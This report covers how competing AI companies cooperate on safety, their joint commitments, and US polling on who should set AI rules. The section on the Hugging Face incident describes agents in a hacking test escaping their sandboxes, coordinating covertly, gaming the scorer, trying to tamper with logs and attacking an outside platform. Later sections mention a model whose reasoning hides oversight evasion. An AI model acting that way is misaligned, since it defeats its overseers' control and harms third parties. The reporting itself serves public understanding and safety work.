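# Cooperation between AI companies on responsible development: what people ask for, what companies have done, and what stands in the way

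## What does cooperation between AI companies mean?

Cooperation between AI companies on responsible development is joint action by competing firms to keep the risks of their most capable systems tolerable. It ranges from warnings passed between security teams to a possible agreement to hold back new models. The worry behind it is that companies racing one another will each spend less on safety than all of them would like. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then researchers at OpenAI, made this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when the industry was far smaller. Between September and December 2026, leading companies agreed to shared promises at the White House and at Buckingham Palace, and three of them were planning their own standards body.

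### The companies and what they compete for

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, though the term has no exact cutoff. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a working definition that includes the developers with the most computing power and those with less whose models can compete worldwide, such as the leading Chinese labs.

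The top five AI companies by computing power are American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and SpaceXAI, which many documents still call xAI. Epoch AI measures their capacity in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for the end of 2025: about 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The estimates are uncertain enough that DeepMind, whose range runs from 1 million to 2.5 million, may have had more than OpenAI.

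Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. The gap in capability is smaller. In October 2026, the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills came from the Chinese firm Z.ai, and it matched the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. An agreement that covers only American companies therefore leaves out competitors that are about half a year behind.

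All these companies compete for the same customers. OpenAI serves around a billion users, but businesses pay well and they switch providers. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business accounts in March 2026 and in monthly active users a month later, according to Okta, which sells the software that employees use to log in to their work applications. Okta's data covers only firms that use its software. The companies also compete for computing power and the money to pay for it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending left the industry without enough computing power to meet customer demand. Investors were also comparing the companies' spending, and demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because it spent so freely. The companies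 compete for staff as well. Askell and colleagues list research talent, hardware and data as resources that can become scarce and give an advantage to whoever gets them first.

AI companies already do business with their rivals when it is profitable. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies, including Google, while SpaceX rents computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google. These contracts do not in themselves make models safer, and people who call for AI companies to cooperate mean something other than such commercial deals.

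### Responsible development

Askell and colleagues define responsible development as keeping the risk that an AI system harms its users or society acceptably low and, ideally, making the system more likely to do good. A responsible company tests safety and security during development, studies the likely social effects before release, and is willing to delay a release or abandon a project that fails these checks. Responsible development covers accidents, deliberate misuse, and what Askell and colleagues call structural risks, meaning harms such as mass unemployment or military conflict that come from the way a technology changes its surroundings.

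Askell and colleagues count a risk as acceptably low if most people would consider it tolerable given the severity of the harm, and if the evidence behind the risk estimate is also acceptable. The tolerable risk of an irreversible catastrophe is very low. A company that releases a harmless product without testing it has not developed it responsibly in this sense, because it has no evidence that the risk was low. The definition is usable, but it relies on the judgement of "most people" and doesn't specify who consults them or what happens when experts disagree about the evidence. For simplicity, Askell and colleagues also treat responsibility as a yes-or-no matter, though they grant that it comes in degrees.

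Care of this kind costs money and time. It can also make a product worse in the eyes of a buyer: a speed limit on a self-driving car makes it safer and slower. Where being first to market is worth a great deal, delay may be the largest cost of all. (Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage of being first may turn out weak in AI, in which case the temptation to hurry shrinks.)

In their terms, a company cooperates when it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects when it lets that level drop. Companies can cooperate in this sense and still compete. Two companies could agree that neither will release a model until outsiders have checked whether it helps people make biological weapons, while competing freely on price, speed and how well their models write code. Management scholars call this mixture "coopetition", and other dangerous industries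 practise it. American nuclear operators have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice among firms, and the US chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care.

Companies can cooperate in this sense without meeting. If each of two companies keeps testing properly because it expects the other to do the same, they are cooperating. But neither can easily see what the other does, and most proposed arrangements are ways to make such conduct visible or to penalize companies that stop.

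### Forms of cooperation

The arrangements differ in how much a company gives up by joining. From the least demanding to the most:

1. Sharing information. A company tells its rivals about an attack, a flaw or a dangerous ability that it has found, and gives up a little secrecy in exchange for their warnings. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading developers fund, signed an agreement to exchange such information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sorts into vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern".
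2. Joint research. Companies put people, data or money into a problem they share, at the price of their researchers' time and some risk that ideas close to a product leak out. Askell and colleagues suggest building common datasets for safety research and common defences against the misuse of synthetic media.
3. Testing each other's models. A company lets a competitor's experts look for faults in its product and, usually, publish them. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models and published the results.
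4. Common standards. Companies settle on one way to run a test or report an accident, and each loses some freedom to decide for itself what is good enough. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, offered in AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort of this kind.
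5. A body that audits and sanctions its members. Here companies give someone else the power to inspect them and to punish them. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), and the reported model is FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, as Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted.
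6. A coordinated slowdown. Developers agree to delay training or releasing more capable models, and so give up speed, which is much of what they compete on. It is so far mostly a demand from outside: Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe Team Human, a new public movement that wants an international agreement to slow AI down.

The order is rough, since a vague common standard may demand less of a company than one thorough test by a competitor. The more demanding arrangements also depend on the less demanding ones. An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and nobody would trust a slowdown without some way to check who was still training.

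Real cases do not always fit one heading either. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, so this was not joint research. The companies told the public together, after consulting the US government closely on what to disclose and when, and backed the government's call for a faster move to newer encryption. Each is also bringing forward its own move to the first half of 2027. This is a substantial joint act between two fierce competitors, though it was easy in one respect, because neither loses customers to the other by it.

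### Laws, promises and collusion

Obeying a law is different from cooperating. A developer has to follow California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, whatever its rivals do, and the state can penalise it if it does not, so compliance depends little on trust between competitors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines how the state is putting the Act into practice. Law and cooperation can still influence each other. The AI Security Institute hopes that the best practice it works out with developers could later inform formal technical standards.

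A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. Some companies make such promises alone. In 2018 OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can do) before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". No rival promised anything in return. A company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it will respond to them, is also a promise it makes alone, unless a law requires it.

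Other commitments are joint. In the most prominent current one, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Nvidia signed as a chipmaker. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, summarises the four-point plan as independent audits and stronger internal controls. CBS News also uses "morally binding" in its headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes the text as a voluntary document that points towards self-regulation.

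In early December the White House's AI task force and the developers agreed on deadlines for safety measures. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the companies are to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses them. The commitment therefore remains voluntary, in the sense used here, until someone attaches a penalty.

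The newest joint text, the Dumfries House Principles, is looser still. King Charles presented the ten statements on 4 December, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others helped draft them. They call for humans to remain responsible for the most serious decisions, and their drafters did not intend them to prescribe a system of regulation, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

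When several companies sign the same statement, they are cooperating only in a weak sense, because each can keep or break its word regardless of what the others do. The signatures start to matter between competitors when one company's willingness to accept the disadvantages of keeping the commitment depends on seeing the others accept them too.

Collusion is cooperation at the customers' expense, and competition law (antitrust law, in the United States) exists to stop it. Askell and colleagues contrast a price war with competition that wears down safety. The companies in a price war would all be better off if they could agree to end it, but the public is better off because they cannot. If competition wears down safety, the public loses along with the companies, and an agreement can help both. Price fixing is clearly collusion, unlike sharing news of a cyberattack. An agreement to postpone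 a better product is harder to classify, because it may reduce a danger but also deprive customers of something they would have bought.

### Who has a stake

A stakeholder here is anyone who could gain or lose from how frontier developers behave, whether or not the companies consult them. The first such group is the public, which includes many people who aren't the companies' customers. Askell and colleagues use the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyer. Buyers can refuse to pay for an unsafe car, but pedestrians have no such influence over the company, so a company that considers only its sales will spend too little on protecting them.

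Employees build the systems and often learn of a problem before anyone outside the company can. Independent researchers matter because ordinary users cannot judge the safety of a complex model, but researchers can examine only what a company lets them see. Investors expect a return, so they may be alarmed by a delay that reassures the public. Smaller rivals, including the makers of open-weight models, have reason to be wary of standards written by the largest companies, because everyone else may then have to meet rules designed for firms with billions to spend.

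Governments could in principle compel much of what they now request from AI companies, but many lack the powers to do so. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in the law that include the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a dangerous system. Without such powers, a government that wants to examine a frontier model has to ask the developer for permission.

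## What does the public want AI companies to do together?

The polling company Gallup has come closest to asking the public this question. In a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit focused on US competitiveness in technology, it asked who should write the rules for AI safety and security. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 53% of US adults said companies should work together on a shared set of rules, 54% said the government should make rules for the companies, and 16% said each company should make its own.

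Those shares add up to 123%, so people could choose more than one answer. Government rules and shared company rules together come to 107%, so between 7% and 53% of people chose both. A majority chose shared company rules, but at most 46% chose them without also choosing government rules.

Opinions were more lopsided on who should test an AI system's safety before its release, with 72% choosing independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the company itself. At least 20% chose both the experts and the government. Vigers and Lall don't report how many people wanted companies to test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did that summer.

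Gallup surveyed a nationally representative sample. An automated citation check in Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* (2026) puts the interviews between 25 April and 5 May 2025. If that is right, people answered more than a year before the joint promises of late 2026, and most probably had no particular scheme in mind.

Gallup and SCSP ran another online survey, of 3,152 adults, in June 2026. The summary in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) focuses on AI use and trust, and gives no new figure for shared company rules. The share of people who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 60% in 2025 to 68%, but trust is low and has hardly changed.

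### When people can choose only one answer

Someone who can tick several boxes doesn't have to say which one matters most. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, made people choose. On 10 and 11 June 2026 it surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Many of its questions set two policies against each other and let people say they were unsure. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points and these results, among others:

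| Option that more voters chose | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails for the most advanced models | No regulation of AI developers | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory guardrails for the most advanced models | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation of AI developers | 63% to 17% |
| Formal government review before release | Companies test their own models and the government steps in after problems | 68% to 20% |
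| Required government review | Voluntary government review | 65% to 22% |
| Government-led safety standards | Company-led safety standards | 62% to 24% |

The option of company-led standards let voters choose a form of industry self-regulation, but only a weak one. In the wording that the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reproduces, companies would develop and follow their own standards and evaluate their own compliance. The institute did not offer voters a body that companies set up together and that could inspect or punish its members. Only 37% of Gallup's respondents had wanted companies to test their own systems, so a voter might well reject the company-led option because of the self-evaluation and still like the idea of common rules.

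Support for government-led standards differed little by party and more by age. Democrats preferred them by 67% to 23% and Republicans by 61% to 25%. Voters aged 65 and over preferred them by five to one and those under 35 by 49% to 35%, though the sample included only 215 people in the younger group.

These answers depend heavily on the alternative offered. When the choice was between a ban and no regulation, 63% of voters chose the ban, but only 21% chose the same ban over mandatory guardrails. The institute put both questions to its whole sample, so about four in ten voters chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. Quoting the 63% as support for a ban would be a mistake, and quoting the 24% as total support for company-led standards may be equally misleading, because the institute did not test those standards against having none. They might have won that comparison easily.

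The wording of the options matters too. The institute reports that it paired each option with its strongest objection, but the question behind the 78% to 8% result contains no argument against guardrails. It includes the arguments that guardrails would help stop people using AI to make bioweapons and would keep AI from escaping human control. In 2023 the polling company YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions and got similar answers. This suggests the panel was sound, but it can't show whether the wording was slanted, because YouGov used the same wording.

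The survey asked voters about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest for government safety testing aimed at national security risks, in a question that mentioned critics' fear of too much government influence over private companies. Even there, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. Differences in wording could explain the 19-point range, but they probably don't explain the majority support, which appeared in all eight versions.

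Industry does better when a pollster offers it in several forms. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,000 adults on 18 August 2026. Just Capital is a non-profit that assesses companies' conduct and sells the resulting data to them. It asked who should be responsible for monitoring AI development and safety, and allowed one answer:

- 23% chose a federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines.
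- 18% chose an industry coalition of AI technology leaders.
- 13% chose an international board of industry experts.
- 11% chose an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress.
- 20% were not sure.

The three bodies made up of industry people together drew 42%, nearly twice the federal agency's share. Some of the respondents who chose them probably wanted outside control as well, since one of the three bodies would answer to Congress. Daily users of AI were more likely to choose the industry coalition, at 29%. The sample was not random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error, and the five-point difference between the agency and the coalition is weak evidence of a real preference.

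A few weeks later, 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, as MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported. Public opinion is very unlikely to have changed so fast between August and October. A government agency is one of several arrangements that people like, and fewer choose it when they have to pick a single favourite from a long list.

### Trust in companies and in government

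Most Americans have little confidence in either of the parties that might write the rules for AI, the companies and the government. In February 2026, 59% of the 5,119 adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Even more, 67%, had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, up from 62%.

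Overall distrust of companies held steady, but a gap opened between the parties. Democrats and Republicans were equally distrustful in 2024, but by 2026 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans distrusted companies. Confidence in government changed even more. Among Democrats, the share who doubted that it could regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74% as the White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Among Republicans, the share fell from 70% to 61%. Yet Democrats supported government-led standards more strongly than Republicans did in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. People can apparently want government rules while doubting the officials who would currently enforce them.

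Verasight, a survey company, surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, with a margin of error of 2.8 points (Verasight, *June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026). It sponsored the survey itself (Verasight, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). One question told people that AI companies had proposed regulations for their own industry and asked what these proposals were mainly for. Only 9% thought they were primarily designed to protect the public, while 43% thought they were designed to benefit the companies, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% were not sure or did not know enough to say.

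The answer options were rather leading. The one about benefiting companies included an explanation of how the proposals would do so, by favouring established firms and blocking competition, and this may have made people suspicious who had never considered the matter. The question was also about regulation that companies propose, for example to Congress, rather than rules they would adopt among themselves. But people who distrust the first kind of proposal would probably distrust the second too.

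Verasight also asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. About half (49%) chose the government, 15% chose the companies, and 35% were unsure. Asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they knew too little about the matter to judge. The government got roughly double Anthropic's share of the remaining answers.

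Because people trust neither side much, they want outside checks. In the same survey, 89% supported requiring independent evaluators to review the most powerful AI systems before deployment, and 89% supported requiring companies to publish their safety test results. Verasight didn't let people say they were unsure, which made both figures higher. The AI Policy Institute included that option when it asked about mandatory safety tests before release, and found 71% in favour, 13% against and 16% unsure. Excluding those who were unsure, support was 85%, close to Verasight's result.

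Other pollsters found the same preference for outsiders in the autumn of 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people trusted independent experts from outside both government and the AI industry more than anyone else to regulate AI. Navigator is a progressive polling project that also publishes advice on political messaging, so it has an interest in such findings, but its results on this point agree with Gallup's and Quinnipiac's.

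However, some of this support may come from the appeal of the word "independent." Somebody has to choose the experts, pay them and get them access to the models, and these results don't show whether people would still consider the experts independent if AI companies paid them.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 and asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). People could choose one answer: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a partnership between government and business, a partnership of several nations, no oversight, or none of the above.

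"None of the above" was the most popular answer. More than half of the people who chose a named arrangement picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as giving no opinion, but some people may have chosen it because they trusted nobody on the list.

Sargent and colleagues also found that people who cared more about monitoring advanced AI were less inclined to leave AI to private firms. Respondents had rated the importance of monitoring earlier in the survey, on a scale up to ten. With age, income, sex and views on China held constant, each extra point was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing the multinational partnership over "none of the above", and about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms.

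The study is often relevant to AI companies' plans but does not quite test them. It asked who should run AI systems, not who should supervise the companies that run them, and its answer options did not include a group of companies acting together.

### Safety against speed, and against China

Joint safety rules could slow AI companies down, and the most common objection to slowing down is that China would pull ahead. Several pollsters have asked people to weigh safety against speed. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80% said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. Support for maintaining rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. The word "maintain" may have raised support by suggesting that such rules already existed. Gallup did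 not ask which rules respondents had in mind.

Of the same respondents, 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. A large majority also chose rules over speed, so many people must hold both views.

Americans who want the US to lead in AI differ in how strongly they want it. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults considered it extremely or very important for the US to be the world leader in AI, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. The first two groups add up to 77%, close to Gallup's 79%, but only about half of those people felt strongly. Republicans (54%) were more likely than Democrats (34%) to call American leadership extremely or very important. More respondents believed that China was ahead in AI (36%) than believed that the US was (12%).

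In April 2026, Change Research, a polling firm that works largely for Democrats and progressive groups, asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the American lead in AI. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose stricter rules, even if China might take the lead. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, although they were more reluctant than Democrats and independents. Swartz reports a similar majority from March 2025, when the firm asked about rules that would make American companies less competitive globally.

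When people rate each goal separately, they again rate competition with China lower. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Verasight found that 46% were very concerned about AI systems that humans could no longer control or shut down, and 25% were very concerned about the United States falling behind China.

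In the Associated Press poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. Pew Research Center had found 63% saying "too quickly" in February. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

In Just Capital's August survey, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that people could evaluate each new model more carefully, half of them strongly and half somewhat. The question mentioned this benefit but no drawbacks, which Just Capital asked about separately. 40% thought the loss of American technological or military dominance would be a major problem if development paused, and 33% said the same of more competition from Chinese models. 35% saw a major problem in the difficulty of getting AI companies in other countries to cooperate, which is the main practical obstacle to a coordinated slowdown.

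Daily users of AI were the most willing to slow it down, with 78% supporting a pause, including 49% who supported it strongly. This is somewhat surprising, since a delay would deprive them of better tools. They were also more likely than others to see major problems with a pause, so they do not seem to support it out of ignorance of its costs. However, a sample of 1,000 contains relatively few daily users, and it would be good to see another pollster repeat the result.

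A company that joined a pause might gain some goodwill. In the same survey, 51% said a pause would increase their trust in AI companies, but only 18% said it would do so a lot. People are not very good at predicting their feelings, so even that figure may be too high.

Cooperation with other countries is popular, but less so than rules at home. Gallup asked how the US should develop its AI technology, and 42% preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of close allies, and 14% alone. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about safety standards shared with other countries, and told them that opponents say China would keep developing AI without restrictions. Voters supported the standards 55% to 26%, and Republicans supported them 49% to 33%. The mention of China may partly explain why this was one of the institute's weakest results, but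 the institute did not ask the question without it.

### Why people can want both shared rules and binding law

A majority in Gallup's sample supported shared company rules, while only a quarter of the AI Policy Institute's sample preferred company-led standards. The surveys sampled different people in different years, but the same people could have given both answers, because someone can support shared company rules and still prefer another approach.

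A voter might prefer a law, accept an agreement among companies as second best, and strongly oppose letting each company set its own rules. In Gallup's survey, she would choose both government rules and shared rules. She would choose the government when the AI Policy Institute made her pick one, and the federal agency from Just Capital's list, which allows only one choice. The same opinion would count as support for government in all three surveys, but as support for cooperation between companies only in Gallup's.

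People also have good reasons to want both at once. Companies know their own systems and can agree on a testing method much faster than a legislature can write one, while a government can force an unwilling company to comply. Someone who distrusts both, as many of Pew's respondents evidently do, may hope each will monitor the other. Some people may support shared rules simply because Congress has not acted.

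Many people would let companies help write the rules, but far fewer would let a company judge its own compliance, and fewer still would give the industry the last word in a dispute. In June 2026, 22% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred voluntary government review to required review. Three months later, six companies signed a voluntary commitment at the White House. On this evidence, most people would consider it a start at best, although none of the polls cited here asked about the commitment itself.

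The 53% may overstate public support for cooperation. Many of them may have answered favourably because "work together" sounds pleasant, and Gallup did not mention that the companies might write rules to suit themselves. If it had, some of the suspicion that 43% expressed to Verasight would surely have appeared in Gallup's results too. A pollster could test this by describing the same industry agreement to two random halves of a sample and giving only one half an argument against it.

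### What the surveys leave out

All of these surveys polled Americans. Most of the companies are American too, but people elsewhere use the same models and would be affected by any agreement. They may well differ from Americans in how much they trust their own governments or American firms, which surveys of Americans can't show. People in countries outside the race with China are also likely to see it differently.

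Many of these opinions are probably weakly held. A third of Verasight's respondents could not judge the industry's motives, and a fifth of Just Capital's could not say who should monitor AI safety. The AI Policy Institute, Navigator and Just Capital also have causes to promote. Gallup, Pew and the Associated Press have less at stake, and their findings point in the same general direction. But even neutral polls on AI regulation include answers from people who have never thought about it.

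The pollsters have also described cooperation in very general terms. They have not asked whether an industry body should be able to fine its members or keep a model off the market, or whether people would still want companies to agree on safety if that weakened competition between them. Whether joint rules are worth having depends on these details, and people may care about them once someone explains them.

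Most importantly, pollsters didn't ask people what they would give up for safety. People said they accept slower development, but nobody asked whether they would pay $5 more a month for a chatbot that outsiders had tested, or wait six months for a better one while a rival's was already on sale. Customers who support a slowdown in a survey can still switch to a company that didn't slow down.

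## What do employees, experts, investors and governments ask of the industry?

Employees, researchers, investors and officials follow AI companies more closely than most poll respondents do. They address most of their demands to single companies or to governments, and only occasionally ask rival companies to act together. They most often ask for independent people to examine what the companies build. This request became more urgent after July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company.

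### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) could hack, using exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had nevertheless coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 1,200 of them used it between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a general way to cheat at ExploitGym, as Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary with the same title. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test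 was scored. The incident gave people who wanted outside scrutiny of AI companies a concrete example of a leading developer failing to contain its own agents.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had invited METR to investigate. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact their report before publication. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Their access was unusually good, but OpenAI could have refused it.

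OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic's disclosure of escapes by its own models came about a week apart, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards.

### Employees who resigned

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years researching pretraining, the first stage of training a large model, mostly at OpenAI. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and of racing towards AI that improves itself. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

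According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the companies' safety work is inadequate to the pressure they are under, and that private companies should not decide alone to develop such capabilities. He did not call the safety work fake. His most specific proposal was that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*.

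*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) criticised Coxon for not saying what people should do about the danger. That is a little harsh, since a ban is a definite idea. But somebody has to impose a ban, and a law would work very differently from an agreement among companies.

Several people who still worked at the companies backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Two members of OpenAI's safety staff said, in a personal capacity, that the companies should slow down.

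Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, thinks people need not worry about extinction by 2030. He still accepts, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), that Coxon was in a position to describe what people at the two companies commonly think. The replies seem to be good evidence that some senior safety researchers fear a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence of how likely one is. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, and people who choose to work on AI safety probably worry about catastrophe more than their colleagues do.

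Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels resigned from Google DeepMind the same month. According to *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Chughtai warned that AI progress may be outpacing alignment research, and Engels warned that advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years. If Chughtai is right, alignment research has to speed up or AI progress has to slow down. A single company can hire more alignment researchers but can't slow the whole industry.

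### Requests that cross company lines

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of two rival companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, together published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for measures that each company could adopt by itself: letting staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and promising not to retaliate against people who speak out.

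*We Will Not Be Divided*, an open letter from Google and OpenAI employees in February 2026, asked the two companies' leaders to jointly refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The signatories feared that each company would give in because it expected the other to.

Google later signed a deal with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had urged stronger restrictions for months and resigned because he thought the deal lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance. About 600 Google employees had opposed the deal, according to *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Employees of different companies can apparently agree even when their employers do not.

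A technical request had wider backing. In July 2025 around forty researchers published a position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, asking developers to build standardised tests of how well their models can be monitored this way. Many models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and a person or another model reading it may notice a plan to cheat. The researchers called this ability to monitor models new and fragile. They came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Britain's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, according to The Next Web (2026).

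This request is well suited to joint action. A developer might get a better model by letting it do more of its reasoning in internal computation that nobody can read. If one company does this and gains customers, the others will be tempted to follow, and they will all lose a useful safety check. A common test wouldn't remove that temptation, but it would show which companies had made the change.

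By September 2026, supporters of the 2025 paper were divided. OpenAI had released a model called Astra, whose reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, a co-author of the paper, was arguing in public with Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Pachocki wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He was apparently worried that competitors would make their own models harder to monitor if they believed OpenAI had already done so. This could happen even if the belief were false, so companies have a reason to tell each other accurately what they have built.

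### The dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who are listed first on the monitoring paper, later worked at OpenAI. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed both, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni was also doing "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI monitorable.

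OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not disclose what the three dismissed employees had done.

The three researchers gave different accounts of what had happened to them:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
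- Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked them to.
- Balesni said that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests. According to the researchers' joint letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

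They also denied having leaked concerns about Astra to *The Information*, a technology news site.

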